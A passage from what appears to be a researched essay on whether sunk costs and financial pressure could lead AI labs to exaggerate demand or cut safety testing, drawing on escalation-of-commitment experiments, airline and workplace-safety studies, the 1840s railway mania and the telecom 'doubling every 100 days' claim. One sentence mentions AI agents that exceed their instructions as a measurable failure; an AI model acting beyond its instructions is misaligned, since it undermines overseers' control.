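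The aircraft experiment found a far larger effect, but the choices were hypothetical. Students imagined running a company that had put $10 million into an aircraft invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million on such an aircraft against the same competitor, with no money already invested, and 10 (17%) said they would.

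But the two groups were not facing quite the same choice. An aircraft that costs $1 million in total might be worse than one that costs $10 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked another group about starting a $10 million aircraft, and again 10 out of 60 said yes. This group would have had to pay ten times as much as the students who were finishing theirs, so neither comparison keeps both the quality of the aircraft and the remaining cost the same. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* summarises later experiments, which found that being close to completion matters more than the money already spent. A lab would then feel a stronger pull to finish a nearly built data centre than to honour a contract for one that nobody has started.

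Arkes and Blumer also asked people to estimate the aircraft's chance of financial success. The 76 people who had already put money into it gave an average estimate of 41%, and the 82 who had not gave 34%. Of all the sunk-cost experiments, this one bears most directly on capability claims, since it suggests that a lab's executives could come to believe sincerely in their products because they had spent so much on them. However, the difference was small and barely reached statistical significance, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to invest or followed from their decision to do so. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel later gave some participants the precise odds of success. These participants still favoured the project that had already cost money, so the effect does not depend on overestimating the chance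 of success.

Arkes and Blumer explained the sunk cost effect by saying that people hate to look wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of Arkes's later work on that idea, reproduced the results of two of three studies.

Training in economics seems to offer little protection. In another of the 1985 experiments, students said which of two ski trips they would take if they had bought tickets for both and the trips fell on the same weekend. In the first group, 54% chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the question with 181 other students, about a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics. The drop from 54% to 34% is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure from this literature.

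### Managers who back their own failures

A lab's chief executive has usually chosen the strategy that the lab is paying for. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people are more reluctant to change course when they chose it themselves, a tendency now known as escalation of commitment. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer in a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others learned that a colleague had already chosen. All then saw how the divisions had performed over five years and split another $20 million between the two. Staw reported that people gave more to the division chosen earlier if they had chosen it themselves, especially when it had done badly.

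In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 400 people recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million people allotted, on average, to the division that had received the first $10 million.

| How that division had performed | People who had chosen it themselves | People who inherited the choice |
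|---|---|---|
| Well | $11.49m | $9.02m |
| Badly | $8.41m | $6.99m |

After bad results, the people who had made the choice gave the division about a fifth more than those who had inherited it, as Staw's theory predicts. But they still gave it less than half the money, and less than they would have given a successful division. Responsibility also made a bigger difference after good results ($2.47 million) than after bad ones ($1.42 million), whereas the theory predicts the reverse. Dhanda and colleagues describe the result as partial support. They also could not reproduce a 2007 finding that responsibility and the prospect of regret cause escalation.

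Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no escalation among 365 Polish speakers, a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. Participants gave more to whichever division had done well, regardless of who had chosen it. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not have participants justify their first choice in writing. Nobody has shown that this omission explains the different result, but it might if defending a decision makes people more committed to it. That would be bad news for AI labs, whose executives regularly defend their strategies in public.

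Earlier results were also mixed. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where people had made the bad choice themselves. None of the groups escalated. Some took money away from the failing division, and others split the funds about evenly. Białek and colleagues list other attempts, including one that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones.

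### What the averages hide

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 160 studies of why people continue failing projects. It found strong evidence that people are more likely to continue if they have already spent money or time on the project. The causes it examined include managers protecting their image, managers whose interests differ from their employer's, and lack of information. Only some of these are errors of reasoning, so telling managers about the sunk-cost fallacy would not remove the rest.

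Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, averaged 100 comparisons and found a sunk-cost effect of about half a standard deviation. This means a typical person who has already paid is keener to continue than about 69% of people who have not. The average was slightly lower, at 0.44 standard deviations, for decisions about whether to continue a project, which are the relevant ones here.

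But the results varied widely. By the usual measure, about 93% of the variation between comparisons reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some careful tests with real stakes found no sunk-cost effect. In Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. In a treasure-hunting computer game, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Effects of wasted effort have also been unreliable. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a finding that another researcher failed to reproduce in three attempts.

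Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 unpublished studies with no effect to lower the average effect to 0.2, so publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect. It could still explain much of it, since most of the studies came out before researchers began registering their plans in advance.

Two findings about sunk costs would be worrying for a lab with decade-long contracts. Roth and colleagues found a larger sunk-cost effect on decisions to continue projects when a long time separated the first investment from the next. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a 2005 analysis of 20 experiments that found stronger effects for information-technology projects than for others.

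The largest gap in the research is that participants usually had nothing to lose. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most escalation experiments use hypothetical scenarios, and that almost none have tested the effect of personal responsibility with real consequences. Unlike a student who misallocates an imaginary $20 million, a chief executive can lose a job, a fortune and a reputation, which might encourage more careful thought or more stubbornness.

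Professional sport offers rare evidence of how experienced managers treat sunk costs. In 1995 Staw and Ha Hoang studied whether American basketball teams gave too much playing time to underperforming players on whom they had used early draft picks. In a 1999 reanalysis, Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber found a weaker effect than Staw and Hoang had reported. Their result suggests that AI labs probably have a modest bias towards expensive choices, but that bad enough results can overcome it.

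### When carrying on makes sense

These experiments cannot show that a lab is irrational to persist with an expensive strategy. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, discussed earlier, argue that past spending is irrelevant only in the special case where each further dollar is exactly as likely to finish the project as the one before. In most projects, what a company has already spent is some evidence of how much it still has to spend.

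Suppose a new kind of model would be worth $6 billion, and researchers think it will take either $5 billion or $20 billion to build, with equal odds. A lab should not start, because the first $5 billion buys only an even chance of $6 billion, which is worth $3 billion. If it has started anyway and spent $4 billion, it should continue, because one more billion now buys the same chance. If it reaches $5 billion without success, it has learned that it needs another $15 billion, and it should stop. An outsider who saw the lab continue after spending $4 billion might wrongly call this a sunk-cost fallacy.

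Persistence can also benefit people because others admire it. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that participants rated people who continued after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. The pattern reversed when there was no prior investment. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reported three experiments, with 3,888 participants, in which people who escalated their commitment were also trusted more.

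An executive at a lab that has to keep raising money may still defend a strategy they privately doubt, because investors, staff and suppliers would see a retreat as weakness. For such a lab, this is a more plausible source of pressure than a personal dislike of waste. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* mentions an unpublished 2001 paper which found that companies were significantly more likely to cancel projects when their top managers left. That fits the idea that managers protect their own decisions, although new managers may also cancel their predecessors' projects because of internal politics.

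### Do people treat silence as bad news?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory of unravelling, which holds that people infer bad news from silence. One player in their laboratory game saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. If both reasoned as the theory assumes, the second player would conclude from silence that the number was 1.

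In practice the informed players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, because the guessers were not suspicious enough. If players hide every 1 and 2, and these are equally common, the best guess after silence is 1.5. If guessers say 2.5 instead, a player holding a 2 gains by hiding it. Jin, Luca and Martin found that the informed players predicted the guessers' behaviour accurately on average, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. Guessers became more sceptical when repeated feedback showed them which numbers had been hidden.

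Cinema audiences make a similar mistake with their own money. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), studied films that distributors had withheld from critics before release. These films earned roughly 10% to 30% more than others of similar quality, apparently because some people did not take the missing reviews as a warning. The main doubt is whether the films were comparable, since distributors may withhold a film for reasons that also affect its sales.

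Readers of a system card are in a worse position than filmgoers or the players in the laboratory experiments. Filmgoers find out within two hours whether a film is bad, and the players became more sceptical as they got feedback. When a lab does not report a test, readers may never learn the result. Professional investors and regulators should be better than students at interpreting such omissions, but they also need feedback to learn from.

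### Safety when money is short

The best-known study of money and safety, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), compared the profits and accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. Because accidents can also reduce profits, Rose used profits from before the accidents. It is harder to rule out poor management, which could reduce both profits and safety.

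Madsen (2013) later found a more complicated relationship in *Perils and Profits*, with accidents and incidents most likely at airlines whose profits were close to their targets. An airline just short of its target can reach it by saving a little on maintenance or training, while one far behind cannot and one far ahead does not need to. If Madsen is right, the danger is greatest when a small saving could determine whether a company meets its target.

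In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel found the same pattern in a much larger data set. They compared injury rates at American workplaces with how closely each company's earnings matched stock-market analysts' forecasts. About one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill because of the job in years when the company met or just beat the forecast, compared with about one in 27 in years when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. The difference is around 12%, or 46 extra cases a year for every 10,000 workers.

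They also found that companies that just met forecasts had increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which suggests how this happens. This matches Stein's prediction that managers will cut what investors cannot see. However, companies do not end up just above a forecast at random. A sudden rush of orders could both lift earnings to the forecast and tire out the workforce, without any manager trading safety for profit.

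The link was stronger where unions were weaker and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its workers' claims. Companies seem to have cut safety most where injuries cost them least. This is worrying for AI because the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

A shortage of cash has similar effects to an earnings target. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw used government data on injuries at individual American workplaces and found higher injury rates at companies with more debt. Injury rates also rose after a company's cash flow fell unexpectedly and dropped after it improved. The cash flow results are the most convincing, since companies with more debt might simply be in dangerous industries or have careless managers. A fall in cash flow could still affect injuries in other ways. For example, a company might lay off its newest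 workers, but that would probably reduce injuries, because new workers tend to have more of them.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less. If the injuries caused the lower value, cutting safety often cost shareholders more than it saved, and companies did it because they needed the cash immediately.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017), found that American companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more serious product recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of defects because companies start many of them voluntarily. A company short of money may put off an expensive recall, so recalls could understate the effect of debt on defects. Regulators may also watch troubled companies more closely, which would make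 recalls overstate the effect.

Financial pressure can worsen even the kinds of quality that customers notice at once. Matsa's *Running on Empty?* (2011) showed that American supermarkets that took on heavy debt ran out of stock more often. Tsoy's model of the AI market, discussed earlier, implies that a lab will protect the everyday reliability its customers pay for, but these supermarkets had the same incentive and their service still got worse.

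Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that financial pressure reduces safety in ordinary industries, because they use different data, measure different harms, and mostly have different weaknesses. The effects look moderate where they are easiest to express. Most workers at a company straining to meet a forecast are not injured, and most of the injuries there would have happened without the pressure.

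### Putting safety records in front of investors

Investors can also push companies towards safety if they see the figures. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, required mine operators registered with the securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law changed only where investors would see them.

*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law changed. At the mines covered by the law, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the owners gave up some output for safety.

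The main threat to this result is its timing. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, a few months before the law passed, and the outcry may have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones. Some owners may also have become less willing to record injuries once investors could read about them. But government inspectors issue the citations, so underreporting by the companies would not explain why citations also fell.

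The result suggests that capital markets can make companies safer as well as more reckless. Mine owners with shareholders had reason to cut costs before 2010, yet they still became safer once injuries at their mines appeared in the same document as their profits. The result also shows that the place where information is published can matter even when the information was already public. A lab's safety reports might therefore have more effect in a securities filing than on the lab's own website.

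### How far this applies to AI labs

The industry studies measure debt, cash flow, profits and earnings targets, but not long-term purchase commitments, so they do not show that a lab becomes less safe as its contracts grow. They do support the narrower prediction that danger comes from a near-term shortage of money. If that is right, Anthropic, which can cover the next year's payments, should be under less pressure than its total commitments suggest. OpenAI, which expects to burn far more cash before 2030, looks more like the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, unless investors keep supplying the money. Both labs could behave like the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study if they come to care about quarterly forecasts.

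The mechanism should also apply to AI labs, since testing a model takes time and skilled staff, as maintaining an aircraft does. But a lab differs from a mine in two large ways.

Workplace injuries are common and easy to define. Employers have to record them under standard rules and report them to the government, so researchers can compare thousands of workplaces, although some injuries go unrecorded. No agency keeps an equivalent count of dangerous behaviour by AI models. Much of what outsiders know comes from the labs themselves, so a lab that reports more incidents may have more dangerous models or may just be reporting more honestly.

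The other is that the worst AI accidents are rare, or have never happened. A simple comparison would need about 28,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that Caskey and Ozel found. Suppose instead that one model release in 1,000 caused a catastrophe, and that financial pressure raised the risk by the same proportion, to 1.125 in 1,000. Detecting that would take about a million releases in each group, and the handful of leading labs will not make that many between them. Financial pressure could therefore make catastrophes considerably more likely without anyone being able to show it from the accident record.

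Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as harmful answers or agents that exceed their instructions, which are common enough to compare across labs and over time. But paying customers also complain about these failures, so a good record on them would be weak evidence that a lab had kept up its work on preventing rare disasters. The time and staff that a lab gives to testing for catastrophic risks would be a better measure, because it would reveal a cut long before any accident.

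## What railway and telecom companies claimed during their booms

The British railway industry in the 1840s and the American telecom industry in the late 1990s built far ahead of their revenue, as AI companies are doing now. Both booms ended long enough ago that researchers can compare the claims with the results. The studies of airlines, factories and mines offer little guidance on what people say during such a boom because they compare companies within established industries.

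### Britain's railway mania

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission before it could force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised shows how much promoters planned to build. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the totals as 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and 1,354 in 1847. At the usual cost of about £35,000 a mile, these lines would have cost roughly £330 million, more than half of Britain's annual GDP.

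As with AI commitments, companies spent much less than the headline total. Britain had 6,621 miles of railway in service in 1850, about 4,400 more than in 1844, so companies had by then built less than half of what Parliament had authorised. Even so, railway spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Private investors funded almost all of the railway spending.

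These investors typically paid a deposit and promised the rest in instalments, so many were still paying long after the excitement had passed. The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Yet companies spent more on construction in 1850 than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them and getting nothing. Finishing a project can be sensible even if nobody should have started it, as with a half-built nuclear plant.

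The claim about demand proved wrong. Railways earned about £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852, but Odlyzko calculates that investors were counting on £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Odlyzko inferred the £60 million from investors' plans, and it assumes a much larger network than companies built. A fairer benchmark may be £30 million, which Odlyzko thinks would have left investors fairly happy, but that is still twice what railways earned in 1852.

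Almost anyone could have checked the revenue figure of £60 million, which would have been more than a tenth of GDP and about as much as the country's entire tax burden. The industry also had specialists called traffic takers, who forecast a new railway's revenue by counting the passengers and goods on existing roads and canals. Their forecasts were remarkably accurate in the 1830s, but the method failed badly in the 1840s. Odlyzko argues that a careful look at how it worked would have shown investors that they were heading for disaster.

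Investors had some reason to ignore the sceptics, because people who had listened to the warnings in the 1830s had missed a good investment. The railway mania of that decade had also looked reckless, and its share prices had also collapsed, but many of its lines went on to make money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calculates that the sum invested was equivalent, as a share of GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States, and concludes that the mania was profitable for investors.

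George Hudson, the "Railway King", chaired several large companies and kept up confidence by paying high dividends. In 1849 shareholders' committees found that he had paid some of these out of capital, the money investors had put in to build the lines. Suppose a company raises £1 million and earns £40,000 a year, so that it can honestly pay a dividend of 4%. If it adds £60,000 of its investors' own capital, it can pay 10%, and its shares will look like a bargain until the money runs out. Hudson lost his chairmanships but was never convicted of a crime. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in one of his companies, the York and North Midland. The shares originally cost £50 and at one time rose to £120, but by the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

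Odlyzko treats Hudson's accounts as only part of the explanation, which seems right. False dividends could make existing railways look more profitable than they were, but they do not explain why anyone expected total revenue to grow tenfold.

### Were the investors fooled?

Historians disagree about whether railway investors were irrational. Odlyzko thinks they suffered a collective hallucination, since they had the figures they needed and only had to do ordinary arithmetic. Campbell (2012) argues in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* that they were short-sighted but acted rationally given their expectations, and that their share valuations correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends.

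Odlyzko accepts that many of the investors were not fools, and Campbell accepts that their expectations were wrong beyond the short term. They mainly disagree about whether it is irrational to neglect the long term when the relevant figures are available.

A separate question, and a more important one for AI, is whether the people making the claims believed them. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) discusses Bryer's theory that the mania was a deliberate swindle, in which wealthy Londoners used misleading accounts to take money from middle-class investors in the provinces. Investor records suggest otherwise. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found that very few investors were naive, and that railway insiders put in substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors.

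This suggests, but does not prove, that most insiders were sincere. Someone who lost money on railway shares could have earned more from promoting or supplying railways, and those earnings would not appear in the share records. If the insiders did believe their own forecasts, punishing liars would not have prevented the mania. The same would apply to an AI executive who had become more optimistic after investing, as the participants did in Arkes and Blumer's aircraft experiment.

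### Railway safety before and after Armagh

The Railway Regulation Act of 1840 required companies to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, of accidents that caused serious injury. The Board's inspectors investigated and recommended improvements, but for decades they had little power to make companies adopt them.

Two of their regular recommendations were the block system, which allows only one train at a time into each section of track, and continuous automatic brakes, which act on every carriage and stop the carriages if they separate from the engine. Many companies put off installing one or both. They objected to the cost, and argued that safety devices would make their staff careless and that government rules would blur the companies' responsibility for accidents. Early equipment was unreliable, so these arguments may have been sincere. They were also convenient, because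 delay saved money, and it is hard to tell how much each reason influenced the companies.

Before Parliament made the block system and continuous brakes compulsory, it passed laws in 1873 and 1878 that required railway companies to report how far they had adopted them. By the late 1880s the block system was common on the main English lines, although companies also had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it let them run busy lines more reliably.

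Some companies still lagged behind. On 12 June 1889, a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, whose brakes worked only while connected to the engine. The carriages rolled back into another train, which was already climbing the hill because the line spaced its trains by time instead of using the block system. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months, Parliament passed a law that let the Board of Trade compel companies to adopt block working and continuous automatic brakes on passenger lines.

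The resistance is weak evidence that the debts of the 1840s made railways less safe, because it lasted for more than a generation after the mania, through good years and bad. But it does qualify the encouraging result from American mines, where injuries fell once investors could see the figures. Some railways still lacked equipment that inspectors considered essential after half a century of accident reports and more than ten years of published figures on brakes.

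### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

A 1996 law opened American local telephone service to competition, and companies rushed to build networks to carry internet traffic. Estimates of the cost vary widely, depending on what they include. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that companies spent $35 billion on new networks in two years. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes Odlyzko's estimate that $150 billion was wasted on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

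Many of these companies justified their spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* cites an industry report that traces the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, the telephone company that owned UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. That year, a white paper by the software company Inktomi quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, as estimating that traffic was doubling every 100 days.

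The U.S. Department of Commerce repeated the claim in an April 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The report attributes it to UUNET on page 8 but presents it as fact on page 2. The Associated Press then reported it as something the government had said, although it was a company's estimate and the department had not measured any traffic itself.

Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* named WorldCom as the department's only source. That may be slightly wrong. TaoSecurity looked up the reference for page 2 and found a telephone interview with someone at the research firm J.D. Power, who may or may not have been repeating WorldCom's figure.

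Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that Internet traffic was only roughly doubling each year. The table starts from the paper's estimate for December 1996 and shows how quickly the two rates diverge.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days since 1996 |
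|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

After four years, the claim was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The estimates are rough because most carriers kept their data private, but no plausible error in them could explain a difference that large.

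The claim was true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online and traffic grew about a hundredfold. But anyone could have worked out that this growth had not continued. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million internet users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could receive no more than 28,000 bits a second.

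Even so, James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, gave a similar figure in a book that year. He later told Dreazen that the markets had believed the story "lock, stock and barrel".

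### Capacity, traffic and silence

WorldCom denied that it had meant to mislead anyone and told Dreazen that the figure referred to its own network's capacity, or how much traffic it could carry. Odlyzko, one of the claim's earliest critics, later accepted part of this defence. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own capacity between 1997 and 2001, and that the press and public had misunderstood. At a 1998 conference, an industry expert asked the UUNET executive John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing the difference. In another message, Odlyzko (2010) cited an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell correctly described traffic as doubling each year.

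The defence does not cover what UUNET's chief operating officer told the Washington Post in September 2000, that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. He was plainly talking about use, and by then the claim had been false for about four years.

The confusion between capacity and traffic is probably the most useful part of this history for AI. A company that is building quickly can always point to its growing capacity, and it may sincerely treat that as a sign of demand. Similarly, a lab's contract for $100 billion of computing power is evidence of what the lab expects its customers to want, but only the customers' payments will show whether it was right.

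In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed during the boom. According to a summary of their replies quoted in Young (2010), experienced engineers at large competitors had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim about the internet's growth was false. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues in a small profession. Others found the myth useful, because nobody looked closely at requests for new equipment while people believed the internet was exploding.

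Senior managers at the internet carrier Genuity decided that publishing the true growth rate would hurt the company. Investors who believed that the whole internet was growing twelvefold would have concluded that a carrier whose traffic only doubled was losing customers. This is close to Stein's model, in which a manager who is the only one to stop exaggerating loses out. But in the model, investors see through the exaggeration on average, and here they did not.

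Coffman and Odlyzko worked at AT&T when they published their measurements, but managers in its internet division were still telling customers in 2000 that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year. When Odlyzko corrected them, they agreed to stop, but many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the correct figure meant that the company was gaining market share. However, the belief that it was falling behind had helped the division get money from head office.

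By 2002 the glut of fibre was obvious. Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use and that the price of capacity had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, which would leave it at about 12% of its starting level. The 2.7% figure exaggerates the overbuilding. Laser Focus World explains that digging trenches costs far more than the fibre itself, so it made sense to lay plenty of spare strands while the ground was open. On the lines that carriers had fully equipped, traffic filled 5% to 15% of capacity. That is still low, although a reliable network always needs ample spare capacity.

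People still disagree about how much of the damage WorldCom caused. *The Failure of Good Intentions* argues that WorldCom's false traffic reports encouraged competitors to build too much, and that competitors had reason to believe the reports because WorldCom dominated the business and answered to regulators. Kevin Werbach, a former official at the communications regulator, told Dreazen that nobody had forced companies to build so many redundant networks. His criticism seems fairer when applied to companies that copied their competitors after October 1998, when anyone who looked could find Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate.

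### Loans, swaps and paid enthusiasm

The telecom boom also had a form of circular financing. Lucent, the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, lent customers money to buy its products. Its revenue in 1999 was $38.3 billion, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. By September 2000 it had agreed to provide up to $6.7 billion of credit, according to the annual report quoted in the *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. Treasury & Risk (2002) puts the peak at more than $8 billion. In 2001 and 2002 Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and loans that customers might not repay.

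One of those customers was Winstar, a start-up that sold wireless internet connections. A finance professor who looked at its balance sheet decided in about three hours that it could not survive, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001). Lucent had more information than the professor, but it also had an incentive to report sales. In a court filing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2005) alleged that Lucent employees hid side agreements with customers, and that a Winstar officer helped disguise the timing of one at the end of Lucent's financial year. This fits the theory that exaggeration is worst just before results are due.

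Global Crossing and Qwest, which both owned large fibre networks, used capacity swaps to similar effect. If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years, the payments cancel out. But each can report a profit of $95 million in the first year by counting the sale as revenue immediately and spreading the cost of its purchase over 20 years. Investors who saw rising sales of capacity would assume demand was growing. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and Qwest paid $250 million in 2004 to settle SEC charges of accounting fraud.

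Investment banks helped spread the optimism. They earned fees when telecom companies sold shares, while their analysts advised investors on which shares to buy. In April 2003, ten firms agreed to pay $1,387.5 million over allegations that their bankers had improperly influenced their analysts, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Regulators accused three of the firms of issuing fraudulent research. The settlement required all ten to separate research from banking, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets so investors could check them.

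Jack Grubman, the leading telecom analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry after regulators found that some of his reports had contradicted his real views of the companies (SEC, 2003). He and the ten firms in the settlement neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Scott Cleland, an independent telecom analyst, told Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* (2003) that the value of 14 telecom companies rose from about $100 billion in 1996 to $1.4 trillion four years later, then fell below $200 billion. The settlement came to about 0.1% of that fall, even though it also covered research on other industries. Cleland believed that WorldCom knew its traffic claim was false and that nobody had an incentive to correct it. He was not neutral, because he sold research in competition with the banks, but the engineers' accounts support much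 of his view. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, went to prison for false accounting, not for the company's claims about internet traffic.

### How far AI resembles the earlier booms

Large technology companies were expected to spend $745 billion in 2026, about 2.3% of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion, although some of that goes abroad or to things other than AI. That is a larger share of GDP than the capital investments of American "new economy" firms in 2000, which were $177 billion, or about 1.7%. It is smaller than Britain's railway investment, which peaked at about 8% of GDP in 1847.

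Odlyzko tested the railways by asking whether the economy could plausibly supply the revenue that investors needed, and the labs pass this test fairly easily. Anthropic's obligations average about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, and OpenAI's projected spending averages about $171 billion a year. Together that is about 0.9% of American GDP, whereas the railways needed revenue of more than 10% of Britain's GDP. Both labs also sell worldwide. Simple arithmetic therefore can't rule out the labs getting the revenue they need, but it doesn't show that they will.

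Demand for AI computing has also often exceeded supply, as Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases suggest. That is better evidence than the telecom companies had in 2000, but it is not conclusive, because internet carriers also faced a real shortage in 1997, when manufacturers could not supply equipment fast enough. The building surge that followed made the 100-days claim look more credible, but within five years there was a glut.

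Timing matters more for AI because chips age quickly. The railway investors were roughly right about how large the industry would become. Britain's network grew to about 24,000 miles by the early 1920s, and in 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland earned £109.4 million, far more than the £60 million that had once seemed absurd. Track and fibre could sit underused and still be useful when demand grew. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years of the telecom crash. A chip that sits idle for five years will probably be obsolete, although the building and its power supply will still be useful.

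Odlyzko noticed a similar problem with undersea cables, whose owners sold capacity on 25-year contracts. If traffic doubled each year, a customer would need about eight times as much capacity after three years, and the original link would hardly be worth keeping. A 25-year contract would therefore be useful for only about three years. Long contracts for AI chips carry the same risk, even if demand grows as fast as the labs hope.

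The railway and telecom bubbles left behind useful, cheap infrastructure, but most of the people who benefited from it had not paid to build it. Contemporaries and later historians have also considered Britain's railway network inefficient, though Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one.

The fall in technology shares in November 2026 does not show whether AI is following the same path. Shares can fall because investors doubt the demand for a product, fear new regulation, or face higher borrowing costs. Only doubts about demand would suggest that labs had exaggerated, and even then investors could be wrong, as they were when they gave up on the railways of the 1830s.

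These booms provide much more evidence about demand claims than about safety claims. Fibre-optic networks posed little danger to the public, so telecom companies had few safety failures to conceal. The railways' long dispute over brakes had no clear connection to the mania. Neither case shows whether a lab with large bills would hide a dangerous test result.

Whether outsiders can check a company's claims depends heavily on who holds the data. The US government funded the main internet backbone until the end of 1994 and published its traffic. Private carriers then took over and kept their figures secret, so nobody could directly check the claim about traffic growth that began to spread soon afterward. AI labs also keep their records of how customers use their models private, but a lab that sells shares to the public has to disclose its revenue and faces legal penalties if the figure is false.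 The same laws applied to WorldCom, which in 2002 admitted to more than $7 billion of accounting irregularities.

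## What AI companies tell investors in securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, then annual and quarterly reports for as long as the shares trade. These documents contain risk factors, which warn investors of things that could harm the company. The filings are useful evidence about AI labs because investors can sue over a misleading filing much more easily than over a misleading blog post or interview.

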